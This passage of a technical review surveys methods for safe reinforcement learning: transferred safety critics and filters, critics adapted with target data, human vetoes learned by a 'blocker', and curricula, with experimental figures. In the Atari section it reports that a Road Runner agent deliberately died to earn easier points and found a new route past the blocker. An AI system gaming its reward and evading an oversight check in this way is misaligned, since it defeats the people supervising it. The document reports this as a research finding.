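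The task policy also receives a hidden variable, a list of random numbers drawn at the start of each episode. Different values lead to different routes, such as passing a table on the left or on the right. Training rewards the policy for making these routes easy to tell apart.

In the second stage, "Lab", the robot practises in rooms that resemble the ones where it will work, and collisions now count. The weights of both policies stay fixed, and the published algorithm has no step that updates the safety critic. Learning changes only the distribution of the hidden variable, so the robot more often chooses routes that suit these rooms.

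The Lab stage also provides a guarantee for the finished system. Suppose that training uses N Lab rooms drawn at random from some distribution of rooms. With 99% confidence, the average success rate in new rooms from the same distribution is at least

average success rate in the Lab rooms − √((KL + ln(2√N / 0.01)) / (2N))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Lab training has moved the distribution of the hidden variable. If the distribution has not moved, KL is 0, and the formula subtracts 0.195 with 100 rooms and 0.066 with 1,000. The same formula works for the rate of avoiding collisions. Hsu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of it. In their simplest rooms, the guaranteed safety rate rose from 79.3% with 100 Lab rooms to 91.1% with 1,000, while the rate measured in new simulated rooms was 95.4% both times.

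Training in a thousand real rooms was impractical, so the Lab was also a simulation, with realistic furniture and room layouts. For the hardware test, a four-legged robot made three attempts in each of ten real rooms.

| | Full method | SQRL | Hidden variable but no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safety rate | 70.8% | none | 30.4% |
| Safety rate in new simulated rooms | 79.4% | 71.3% | 36.7% |
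| Real attempts without a collision | 26 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Real attempts that reached the goal | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

The full method did well in the real rooms, although with so few attempts its lead over SQRL could be due to chance. The results are consistent with the guarantee, but it does not strictly apply to them because it assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the simulated Lab rooms, whereas the researchers chose real rooms of similar layout and difficulty. The guarantee also concerns the average over rooms, so a robot could meet it while colliding every time in a few of them.

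The three safe attempts that did not reach the goal were all in one room, where the filter kept steering the robot away from the centre. When the researchers lowered the minimum allowed predicted clearance from 0.10 to 0.05, the robot reached the goal. In the simulated version of the realistic rooms, however, the same change reduced the success rate from 78.6% to 67.8%. The best threshold evidently varies from room to room, and finding it in a real room means risking collisions there.

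### One filter for many walking policies

*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) takes almost the opposite approach to CrossSafe and leaves the robot's body out of the critic. In many four-legged robots, a planner chooses a forward speed and a turning rate, and a walking policy moves the legs to match them. The filter can change the planner's commands before they reach the walking policy.

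In the filter's model, the robot is a point with a position and a heading, and it moves as commanded apart from some error. The error covers everything the model leaves out, including slipping feet, extra weight and an inaccurate walking policy. The critic assumes that the error always pushes the robot in the worst direction, up to a given limit.

Because the problem has only three variables, a computer can calculate the correct scores on a grid. Lin and colleagues did this for 1,000 random arrangements of obstacles, each with its own error limits, in about half an hour. They then trained a network to reproduce the scores from the robot's position and heading, a laser scan of its surroundings and the error limits. The training data came from calculation instead of trial and error, so no robot had to collide with anything, even in simulation.

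The network's weights then stay frozen, but the robot keeps updating the error limits. It compares its position with where its commands over the past two seconds should have taken it. A gap of 0.6 metres, for example, means an error of 0.3 metres per second. The filter collects these errors over another two seconds, discards the most extreme fifth and sets the limit two standard deviations above the average of the rest. On a slippery floor the limit rises, the scores near obstacles fall and the filter intervenes earlier.

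The score is a predicted clearance in metres, and the filter intervenes when it drops to 0.49. It then makes the smallest change to the planner's command that should stop the score from falling further. Lin and colleagues set the threshold by comparing the network's scores with the correct ones at ten million test points. The network overestimated the clearance by more than 0.49 metres at most 1% of these points. A threshold of 0.99 metres would have reduced this share to 0.1% but made many rooms impassable.

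This guarantee limits the network's errors, not the number of collisions. The test points also came from just 100 simulated arrangements of obstacles, and Lin and colleagues say the guarantee does not carry over directly to the real world.

They tested the filter on a real Unitree Go1 robot in a maze, using five controllers. Each controller made ten runs on a normal floor and ten with an oil-soaked sheet in front of the first obstacle.

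| | Collisions on the normal floor | Collisions on the slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| With the filter | 1 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

With the filter, the robot reached the goal in 87 of the 100 runs and ran out of time in three. The same frozen network protected all five controllers, including two whose planner had no obstacle avoidance. This is the best hardware evidence here that a critic can work with unfamiliar policies and dynamics, though all the runs were in the same maze.

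One controller came from an earlier method called Agile But Safe, which has its own safety critic, trained for that controller's policy. The new filter's critic instead assumes the safest continuation. On the slippery floor, the robot collided in eight of ten runs with the Agile But Safe critic and in one of ten with the new filter. Most of this advantage came from measuring the error. When Lin and colleagues turned off the error measurement in simulation, their filter had a collision rate of 35% with this controller, compared with 20% for Agile But Safe and 25% for no filter.

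Measuring the error mattered just as much with a planner that ignored obstacles. In simulation, the robot collided in 80% of runs without a filter, in 79% with a filter that did not measure the error, and in 8% with the full filter.

The critic can predict collisions with objects that the laser detects, but it can't predict a fall, because its simplified model of the robot has no legs. The robot also measures the error over two seconds. At one metre per second it travels two metres in that time, and it may hit something before the limit has risen. In narrow corridors the filter was so cautious that Lin and colleagues removed the 0.49-metre margin and ignored laser readings from the sides and rear. The robot then got through, but without the calibrated protection against network errors.

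### Finished controllers and robots that are still learning

In both hardware studies, the robots had finished learning before the trials began. No robot learned during the hardware tests by Wu and colleagues or Sue and colleagues either. SOOPER, which was also tested on hardware, transfers a safe policy instead of a critic.

Tests like these show whether a filter can protect a given controller. They do not measure safe exploration, which is harder partly because a learner needs many more episodes, so even a low failure rate can add up to a lot of damage. If Lin and colleagues' robot collided as often during 1,000 episodes of learning as it did in the maze, it would collide about 20 times on the normal floor and 180 times on the slippery one.

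A learner also changes its behaviour in response to reward. A controller that has finished training may never try a dangerous shortcut that the critic wrongly allows, but a learner will take it more and more often if it earns more reward. Lin and colleagues came closest to testing this when a person repeatedly tried to steer the robot into a pillar and the filter turned it away each time. But a learning algorithm can make thousands of such attempts, far more than the few a person can make.

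The Lab stage of Hsu and colleagues measures safety during learning, but in simulation and with a learner that can adjust only its choice of routes. They tested five kinds of Lab, three with simple rooms and two with furnished ones. With their method, the robot had 77%, 4%, 76%, 62% and 23% fewer collisions during Lab training than with earlier methods. They do not say which figure belongs to which Lab, but if the figures follow the order in which they introduce the Labs, the 4% is for the only Lab that changed how the robot moved. There, the robot had higher minimum speeds and so could not slow down as much near obstacles.

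In a second experiment, Hsu and colleagues skipped the Sim stage, and collisions during training in the three simple Labs rose by 60%, 11% and 65%. The smallest increase again appears to be in the Lab with faster movement, which suggests that pretraining helped least where the dynamics had changed. This experiment removed the pretrained policies along with the critic, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the critic. Higher speeds may also cause collisions that no filter could prevent, which would shrink the differences between methods even if the critic's scores were still accurate.

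## Experiments in which the critic is adapted with data from the target

When a critic keeps learning on the target task, a good safety record may come from the pretraining, the later updates, or both. The target data may also contain failures, which published failure counts do not always include.

### Recovery RL: updates without a change of dynamics

Recovery RL is the simplest case because its pretraining data come from the same environment in which the agent later learns. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected most of the data by placing the agent at random positions and steering it into the nearest obstacle. In two other tasks, where a gripper has to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, they added random noise to the gripper's movements near the blocks so that it sometimes knocked one over.

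At every step after pretraining, the algorithm adds the latest experience to the old data and updates the safety critic and the recovery policy. When the recovery policy overrides an action, the algorithm stores the outcome as if the task policy's own proposal had caused it, so the task policy learns that such proposals lead to a retreat. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

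Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its successes plus one by its failures plus one. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the best of five earlier methods. Four of those methods, including SQRL, used the same pretrained critic, so the advantage came mainly from how Recovery RL used the critic. Agents with different safety records can get the same score. An agent with 9 successes and no failures scores 10, and so does an agent with 99 successes and 9 failures.

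Another experiment used a real robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate and rather imprecise arms. It had to learn to move the tip of an arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles, guided only by images from an overhead camera. The pretraining data contained 6,000 steps, 649 of them failures. Over three runs, Recovery RL scored about three times higher than a method that used the critic only to penalise risky actions.

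The remaining failures had different causes in different tasks. In the simulated block task without moving obstacles, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of failures, so the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control in any of the failures, so the critic had missed them all, even though it had trained on the same robot and kept learning.

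In an ablation on the block task, performance fell sharply without pretraining and much less without the later updates. When the dynamics stay the same, the source data apparently contain most of what the critic needs. Recovery RL still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. The full set contained 363 failures, so a typical sample of 1,000 steps would contain only about 18.

Designers who do not trust their source data can start with a pessimistic critic and let later data correct it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues make the critic pessimistic by raising its risk scores for actions that the current policy favours, relative to its scores for actions in the data.

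### How MESA prepares a critic to change

If the source data come from several environments with different dynamics, the obvious approach is to pool them and train one critic. Its scores will then be a compromise between the environments. MESA instead looks for starting weights that a little data from a new environment can quickly improve. Luo and colleagues use a general technique called model-agnostic meta-learning, which repeats four steps:

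1. Copy the critic's weights.
2. Update the copy once with data from one source environment.
3. Measure the updated copy's error in that environment.
4. After doing this for several environments, change the original weights so that the errors measured in step 3 would have been smaller.

If L_i(w) is the critic's error in environment i with weights w, and α is the size of the update, the algorithm minimises the average of

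L_i(w − α × ∇L_i(w))

where ∇L_i(w) is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. Pooling minimises the average of L_i(w) itself, which is the error before the update.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the critic has a single weight w, whose ideal value is 0 in environment A and 1 in environment B. The error is 0.9 × w² in A and 0.1 × (1 − w)² in B. With α = 0.5, one update closes 90% of the gap to the ideal value in A, but only 10% in B.

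| Training method | Starting weight | Gap in A after one update | Gap in B after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Meta-learning | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Pooling puts the weight close to the ideal value for A, where errors are larger, and one update from there cannot correct the critic for B. Meta-learning starts the weight near the ideal value for B, because one update from there is enough to correct the critic for A.

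MESA has three phases. First, it meta-learns the critic from recorded source data. Then it adapts the critic to a small recorded dataset from the target environment and trains a recovery policy on the same data. Finally, the agent learns its task with Recovery RL, which keeps updating the critic and the recovery policy. The first phase optimises the critic's starting weights for a single update, but the second phase makes 100 or 500 updates, depending on the task, so those weights may not be the best starting point.

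### MESA's data and results

Luo and colleagues tested MESA on five simulated tasks. The agent could not directly observe what had changed in the dynamics. In the table, a failure is a recorded step in which the agent was in a failure state.

| Task | What changes | Steps per source environment (failures) | Steps from the target (failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | How a moving point responds to commands | 10,000 (680) | About 100 (15) |
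| Navigation 2 | The same | 10,000 (1,200) | About 200 (36) |
| Cartpole | Length of the pole | About 20,000 (4,500) | 1,000 (200) |
| HalfCheetah | Which joint of a two-legged runner has no power | About 400,000 (14,000) | 40,000 (2,400) |
| Ant | Which joint of a four-legged robot has no power | About 400,000 (113,000) | 40,000 (11,200) |

There were 20 to 25 source environments for each navigation task, 20 for the cartpole, four for HalfCheetah and three for Ant.

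The most useful comparisons for MESA are with a critic pretrained on the pooled source data and with Recovery RL trained only on the target data. All three methods used the same target data and kept updating their critics during the task. MESA reduced failures by up to half compared with earlier methods and completed the tasks about as well as the best of them.

MESA's advantage over pooling was largest for the two robots with a dead joint and small on the navigation tasks. Luo and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour in the navigation tasks hardly depends on the dynamics, especially in Navigation 2, so one critic can work in all the environments. A robot that loses a different joint may need to move very differently to stay upright, and a compromise between several such robots may suit none of them. On the cartpole, MESA did about as well as the other methods.

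The failure curves cover only the final phase, so they leave out the failures in the target data. These range from 15 steps in Navigation 1 to 11,200 in Ant, and make up between 6% and 28% of the recorded steps. Recording continues after a failure, so a robot lying on the ground can add a failure at every step, and the number of separate falls may be far lower. Still, the 40,000 steps recorded in Ant are equivalent to 40 full episodes in which a randomly initialised policy controls a damaged robot. Accident records could replace these episodes only if they came from a robot with the same fault.

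Leaving out these failures favours MESA over the unconstrained agent, which needed no safety data, but not over pooling or Recovery RL, which used the same data as MESA.

MESA can work with less target data. On HalfCheetah, performance hardly changed with a quarter of the data (10,000 steps from ten episodes) but declined with an eighth. If failures were equally common in the smaller set, it would still contain about 600 failure steps.

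In another HalfCheetah test, some of the target robot's joints kept 50% to 95% of their power, while the source data covered only joints with no power. MESA again had fewer failures than pooling and performed the task better. This shows MESA can adapt to a kind of fault missing from the source data. However, a weakened joint is a milder fault than one with no power, so the target robot was not necessarily harder to keep safe.

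### CARL: adapting a model of the dynamics

Models other than the critic can also be adapted. CARL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, transfers an ensemble, usually of five networks, that predicts the next state and whether that state will be catastrophic. In each source episode, the simulator randomly picks an environment, with a particular pole length or car width for example, without identifying it to the agent. The ensemble therefore has to represent the range of results an action might have in an unknown environment.

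On the target task, the agent considers hundreds of possible action sequences and uses the ensemble to predict where each would lead. It gives each sequence the score

predicted reward − λ × g

To calculate g, the agent finds the share of networks that assign a catastrophe a probability above 50% at each step, then adds up these shares over the sequence. The weight λ is 50,000 for an ensemble of five, so if one network predicts a catastrophe at one step, the score falls by 10,000, whereas the driving agent's bonus for reaching its goal is 100. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. It also trains the model further on a mixture of old and new data.

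This approach has two advantages over a safety critic. The planned sequence specifies the future actions, so no continuation policy can become outdated. Every step also helps correct the dynamics model, whether or not the agent fails. The main drawbacks are that planning takes more computation and that the agent looks only 8 to 25 steps ahead, depending on the task.

Zhang and colleagues ran four tests in simulation. They compared CARL with an agent that used the same kind of model without the risk penalty, and with other adaptation methods where those trained reliably.

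| Test | Source environments | Hardest target | CARL's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Lengths from 0.4 to 0.8 | Length 2.5 | Failed in nearly every episode, but later than the others |
| Running with a dead joint | Other joints dead | Front foot dead | Most reward and fewest failures |
| Turning a corner by car | Widths from 0.05 to 0.1 | Width 0.2 | The only method to complete the turn |
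| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball sizes from 0.026 to 0.027 | Size 0.029 | Dropped the balls least often |

CARL's caution helped most in environments that differed greatly from the source environments. With familiar pole lengths and car widths, CARL earned slightly less reward than the agent without the penalty. But with poles of length 1.5 or more, almost every method failed in every episode, so caution only delayed the failure.

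In the driving test, the wider car also changes which positions count as failures. The CARL agent drove more slowly, took a wider turn, and sometimes backed up before completing it. A cautious planner can therefore handle some changes in the failure indicator, even when its catastrophe predictor has learned only from narrower cars.

Making the agent more cautious did not always make it safer. In one driving experiment, a network had to give a probability of only 25% to count as predicting a catastrophe. The agent then often refused to turn and sometimes hit a part of the road's edge that it had never encountered in training.

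A version of CARL without failure labels planned for the worst half of the predicted rewards instead. It earned a reward of about 750 when running with a dead joint, compared with 1,400 for the standard version, so low reward was evidently a poor substitute for failure labels.

CARL performed less well in the comparison by Luo and colleagues. It had the best results on Navigation 1 but made little progress on Navigation 2, HalfCheetah and Ant. Its failure counts on the two robots were generally low, but the robots barely moved, which made them unlikely to hit their heads. Luo and colleagues think the planning algorithm was probably the cause of the poor results. CARL had learned to run in a similar test by its own designers, so the poor results may be partly due to how Luo and colleagues set up the comparison.

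### From recorded data to online learning

Several later methods first train on recorded data and then let the agent learn by acting, usually in the same environment. A pretrained critic can be badly wrong even when the dynamics do not change.

In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied critics that estimate future cost, such as time spent outside a permitted area. They found that such a critic may not even rank actions correctly. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the critic orders actions by their true cost and −1 if it reverses the order.

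| Task and starting points | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball, recorded states and actions | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Rolling ball, random states and actions | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| Car, recorded states and actions | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| Car, random states and actions | −0.24 | 0.13 |

In three of the four cases, the critic tended to predict lower costs for actions whose actual costs were higher. One cause is that training on recorded data usually includes a penalty that raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions. Most of the recorded steps also have no cost, so the predicted cost of familiar actions is close to zero. An agent that relies on these predictions stays close to its old behaviour and learns little.

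The Marvel method corrects the critics before the agent acts. It trains them further on the same recorded data with the standard Bellman equation, without the penalty but with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. The pretrained policy stays fixed during this stage. Because the correction needs no new data, it causes no new failures.

On the ball task, where the cost limit was 20 per episode, the pretrained policy earned a reward of 166 with a cost of 11. After 300 episodes of ordinary fine-tuning, the reward fell to 55 and the cost to 0. Marvel raised the reward to 580, with a cost of 19. When Chen and colleagues started the correction stage with new critics instead of the pretrained ones, the agent ended with a reward of 1 and a cost of 51. The pretrained critics therefore contained useful information despite their poor rankings.

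Marvel also has to adjust the weight that turns cost into a penalty, much like the weight ν in SQRL. On the ball task, one pretraining algorithm ended with a weight of about 1,500, while online learning needed about 0.65. Marvel raises the weight quickly when costs exceed the limit and lowers it when they drop. Costs can still rise sharply when the agent first starts to explore. This rise may be acceptable when the limit allows some cost in every episode, but not for a robot that could break in its first fall.

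In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) stop updating the safety components once the agent starts learning online. They keep the recovery policy fixed because there are too few failures to train it on. Their safety critic is a world model, a network that predicts states and failures over the next few steps, and its weights are also fixed. It scores an action by simulating what would happen if the task policy continued from there, so the policy used in the simulation can still change as the agent learns.

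In four simulated tasks with a robot arm, this method reduced episodes with failures by an average of 43.6% compared with an unprotected learner. Between 879 and 3,393 episodes per task still ended in failure during a million steps of learning. Replacing the world model with a critic like Recovery RL's increased failures in all four tasks, by 92% in the task where the arm had to hit a rolling ball. This comparison changes the type of critic, so it does not show whether updating the world model would have helped.

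The method was more effective on a real Franka arm, which learned three tasks in 50 episodes each. Failures fell by 73.1% on average. This is stronger evidence about safe exploration than tests with controllers that had finished training, because the robot was still learning. But the safety components had been trained on the same robot and task. For each task, a person had spent about 10 to 20 minutes steering the arm into the kinds of failure it was likely to encounter.

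### What a correction costs

The ledge example shows why it can be dangerous to correct a critic that is too optimistic. Suppose the critic learned that staying on the ledge leads to a fall 12% of the time, but on the target task the true figure is 20%. The agent can discover this only by staying and sometimes falling. In 100 attempts, it should expect 12 falls under the old dynamics and 20 under the new ones, and either number could easily vary by three or four by chance. The agent may therefore need about 100 attempts, and about 20 falls, to be reasonably sure the danger has increased.

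The critic can be corrected with fewer failures when danger builds up over several steps. Suppose a walking robot takes a step on a slippery floor and tilts further than the critic predicted. If the critic already gives that tilt a high score, the Bellman update raises the score of the step that caused it. The robot can then learn, without falling, that the step is dangerous. This works only if the critic still gives high scores to the dangerous states, even when the robot reaches them in a different way.

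Correcting a pessimistic critic, such as MESA's at the start, doesn't have to cause failures. But as with SQRL's mask, the agent gets little evidence about harmless actions that the critic keeps blocking.

A known model of the dynamics can replace trial and error, so a robot does not have to crash to learn about a new danger. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) starts with an approximate safety function, which may come from a neural network and is positive for safe states. When the robot detects a new obstacle or a change in the wind, an algorithm recalculates the function. In one version, the algorithm repeatedly lowers the value of any state where even the best available control could not stop the value from falling, until the values settle.

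Tonkens and colleagues tested this on real ground vehicles and quadcopters, which adapted to unexpected obstacles and wind while moving. Their guarantee holds only if the dynamics are known and the disturbances are bounded. The calculation is also usually practical only for systems with fewer than six state variables, too few to describe all the joints of a legged robot. A second version is faster because it recalculates only the parts of the function that need updating.

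Other recent methods use human knowledge to make up for some of the missing examples of failure. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a written description of the safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) first learns a cost model from existing human preferences, then corrects it during policy training with labels for a small number of new trajectories. This labeling doesn't prevent the new trajectories from being unsafe, because the policy has to produce them before anyone can label them.

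## Human supervision and staged difficulty as safe training settings

A person can also review an agent's actions before it carries them out and block the dangerous ones, so the agent learns from the attempt without having the accident. Alternatively, the agent can attempt only easy or protected versions of its task at first and get more freedom as it improves. Either method can keep failures rare even while the agent is a beginner. For reuse, supervision usually produces a classifier of dangerous actions, while staged training usually produces a policy or a schedule.

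### Learning from a person's vetoes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human supervision on three Atari games. They slowed each game so that a person could inspect every frame. If the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The program stored each state and proposed action, labeled by whether the person had blocked the action.

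After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained an image classifier, called the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full game speed. Missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless action, so they set the blocker's threshold low enough to try to catch every catastrophe in the training data.

Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose one event in each game to count as a catastrophe. Without supervision, the agent caused more than 10,000 of them in every game.

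| Game | Catastrophe | Result with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | One death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without supervision |

Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain by dying. A death at the right moment sends the character back to repeat part of level 1, where points are easier to earn than on level 2. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker probably missed this because the position looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised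 agent.

The person had also mislabeled some of the 20,000 training frames. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and then retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. The result in the table comes from the retrained blocker, so it depended on a correction made after many deaths.

The Pong blocker, by contrast, stopped every catastrophe with every new agent the researchers tried, and still let the agents master the game. These included some with different networks, one that used a different learning algorithm, and one that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is good evidence that a classifier can transfer between policies, but the game and the catastrophe stayed the same, and a paddle near the bottom of the screen is easy to recognise.

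The Pong agent also still needed the blocker after mastering the game, because it attempted a catastrophe about once every 100 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always choose its preferred action. They concluded that continued training made the network forget lessons it rarely had to use. An agent that behaves well under supervision may therefore become dangerous again if the supervision ends while it is still learning.

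### How a blocker differs from a safety critic

A blocker, like a safety critic, scores an action before the agent takes it, but it learns from a person's judgement of each action instead of from failure labels. It can therefore learn from data in which the agent attempted catastrophic actions but never carried them out, whereas a critic normally needs some real failures.

The blocker also has no continuation policy. If the person always vetoes "stay" on the ledge, the blocker learns to veto it regardless of what the agent would do afterwards. Its score estimates the probability that the person will object rather than the agent's risk of falling.

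The drawback is that all the foresight has to come from the person. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up just before it entered the forbidden zone. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. If the person doesn't notice that mistake, the blocker can't learn about it from the later loss. A critic can in principle trace the loss back to the mistake, although a low discount factor limits how far.

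A blocker can also be wrong when the dynamics change. Someone who has learned when a car must brake on a dry road may intervene too late on a wet one, and a blocker trained on that person's decisions would make the same error.

*Look Before You Leap* (2021) adds a learned model of the dynamics, which lets the agent predict the results of its actions and correct a dangerous course earlier. The method also stores unsafe examples in a separate buffer because they are so rare that the network would otherwise tend to forget them.

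### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour a blocker requires with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples. Multiplying these figures gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of the person's time.

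The second number depends on how careful the agent is. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once per 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take 9.6 million seconds, or 110 days without a break. Pretraining the agent to be careful can therefore make human supervision take far longer. Supervising an agent that deliberately seeks out danger would take less time, as long as the person can reliably stop it.

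Harder games would also take longer to supervise because their dangers are spread out. The researchers suggested treating a fatal fall from a ledge as the catastrophe in Montezuma's Revenge. They estimated that the algorithms of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a person would have to watch for at least a year. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, 100 million frames would take two and a half years. Faster exploration would shorten this, but an agent that learned faster might also stop attempting catastrophes sooner, making examples of them rarer.

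*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) requires less work from the person, who only has to stop a run when it becomes unsafe. The method uses this feedback to build a warning system that is guaranteed to flag a chosen fraction of the policy's future errors. However, the robot has to reach an unsafe situation before the person responds.

A vision-language model, which relates images to text, could replace the person. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses scores from such a model to train a safety critic without manual cost labels. Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, it reduced safety costs by 57% on average and had a higher success rate than SafeVLA, an earlier method.

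Not every such model can warn of danger in time. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested CLIP on a simulated racing task and found that its danger signal did not rise during the 40 steps before a collision. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models may do better. A critic could also learn to predict collisions in advance, provided that the model at least detects them when they happen.

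### A blocker in unfamiliar layouts

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a blocker still works in environments it wasn't trained on. The agent had to reach a goal in a grid of 25 cells, one of which contained lava. The grids differed in layout but had the same dynamics and rewards. The simulator, rather than a person, labeled actions by whether they led straight into the lava.

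Both the agent's policy and the blocker stayed fixed in the new grids. If the blocker rejected the agent's preferred action, the agent tried its next choice. The episode ended if the blocker rejected every action.

Without a blocker, a standard agent sometimes walked into lava in new grids, even after training on 1,000 others. Adding a blocker made this less common, even with very few training grids. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the blocker reached the goal in fewer new grids than the agent without it. Kenton and colleagues think the blocker was probably rejecting harmless actions. Recognising lava in the next cell is one of the simplest safety judgements, so these errors suggest that a blocker needs varied source data even when the dynamics stay the same.

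This blocker predicts failure only one step ahead. On the ledge, it would correctly score "stay" at 0.12 regardless of the agent's later actions, but it would not flag an action that made a fall inevitable two steps later.

CoinRun, a game in which the agent jumps over lava, contains many such actions. The agent can't change course in mid-air after a bad jump. Kenton and colleagues combined the decisions of five separately trained agents in this game instead of testing the blocker. A similar technique had reduced catastrophes in the grids, but it made little difference in CoinRun.

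Disagreement between the five agents' value estimates helped predict a fall one step ahead when the agents had trained on only ten levels. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead or after training on more levels. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such predictions to call for human help, which could spare the person from watching all the time. But one step before it lands in the lava, the agent is already in mid-air, where even a person could not save it, so a useful alarm would have to come before the jump.

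### A teacher that changes the safeguards

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) automates the choice of when to move a learner from one safeguard to the next. A child learning to ride a bicycle, for example, may start with training wheels, then ride with a parent ready to catch them, and later wear only pads. In the paper, the student is a reinforcement learning agent, and the teacher is a program with a small set of interventions. Each intervention has a set of trigger states and a rule for resetting the student to a safe state when it enters one of them.

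The method relies on two conditions. The first, which protects the student during training, is that the trigger states must surround the failure states, so that the student cannot fail without first entering a trigger state. Any choice of intervention is then safe, so the teacher can choose interventions based on how well the student learns.

The second condition is that, for each intervention, the limits on the expected number of rescues and failures per episode add up to no more than the failure limit for the original task. A policy that meets these limits will then be safe enough without the teacher. For example, a student with 0.08 rescues and 0.02 failures per episode would fail at most 0.1 times per episode on its own, even if every rescue had prevented a failure.

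The teacher's schedule lists the interventions in order and states how well and how safely the student must perform before each switch. To find a good schedule, the teacher tries different ones on a series of new students. In the first test, this took 30 students.

The first test was Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes to avoid. In the best schedule, the teacher began by returning the student to its position one step earlier, which let the student find the goal. Later, the teacher sent the student back to the start after each mistake, so that mistakes had more realistic consequences. In the second test, Lunar Lander, the student had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The teacher first used an intervention that made exploration easier, then one that gave the student more room.

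The table shows success after the teacher had left and the average number of failures per student during training.

| Training | Frozen Lake: success | Frozen Lake: training failures | Lunar Lander: success | Lunar Lander: training failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised schedule | 96.0% | 0 | 89.2% | 1.7 |
| Most successful single intervention | 85.0% | 0 | 79.2% | 3.5 |
| No teacher | 76.8% | 3,076 | 88.5% | 1,251 |

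A student keeps its policy and value functions from one intervention to the next. The value functions help train the policy but don't veto actions. Only the schedule carries over from one student to another. Turchetta and colleagues reused the Lunar Lander schedule with two other kinds of students. Those with noisy sensors failed 2.6 times on average during training, compared with 1,696 times for similar students without a teacher. Those with a smaller network failed 1.9 times on average, compared with 1,175. Their final success rates were two to three percentage points lower than those of the students without a teacher.

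Safe training did not produce a safer agent in Lunar Lander. In one set of runs, students trained with the optimised schedule failed in 10.5% of test episodes, compared with 7.9% for students trained without a teacher. Unlike the blocker in Atari, the teacher is not used after training to correct the remaining errors.

The search for a schedule also causes failures that the table leaves out. The researchers scored each schedule by running the trained students without protection. They describe a protected evaluation that would avoid these failures but underestimate the students' performance, and they did not use it in the experiments.

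*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) points out that the teacher must be trained in advance and that the method solves a narrower problem than most safe reinforcement learning does. The curricula in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) need neither pretraining nor earlier students. One curriculum is fixed in advance, and the other adapts to each agent's performance.

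### Choosing tasks the agent can do safely

A teacher that rescues the student needs some control over the environment, which is easy to get in a simulator but often hard to get elsewhere. In *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) control only which task the agent practises. In their experiments, a task specifies where the goal is and how close the agent has to get to it.

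Ordinary curricula can make training more dangerous. In one maze, a hazardous area lies between the start and the final goals. An earlier method gradually moved the practice goals towards the final ones, which put many of the practice goals inside the hazardous area. For those goals, the agent had to either enter the hazard or stop short of the goal.

The new method, called SCG, has three phases:

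1. It looks for tasks in which the agent incurs little cost, even if it earns little reward, and creates similar ones.
2. Once the median cost is low enough, it looks for tasks with high reward.
3. Once the median reward is also high enough, it moves the tasks towards the final ones, while requiring each task to meet both a cost and a reward threshold.

In the maze, the curriculum routed the practice goals around the hazard. The agent had to aim for zero cost, but the curriculum used a looser threshold of 0.25 in the maze, the cost of entering the hazardous area once. The method makes unsafe practice less likely but does not prevent it.

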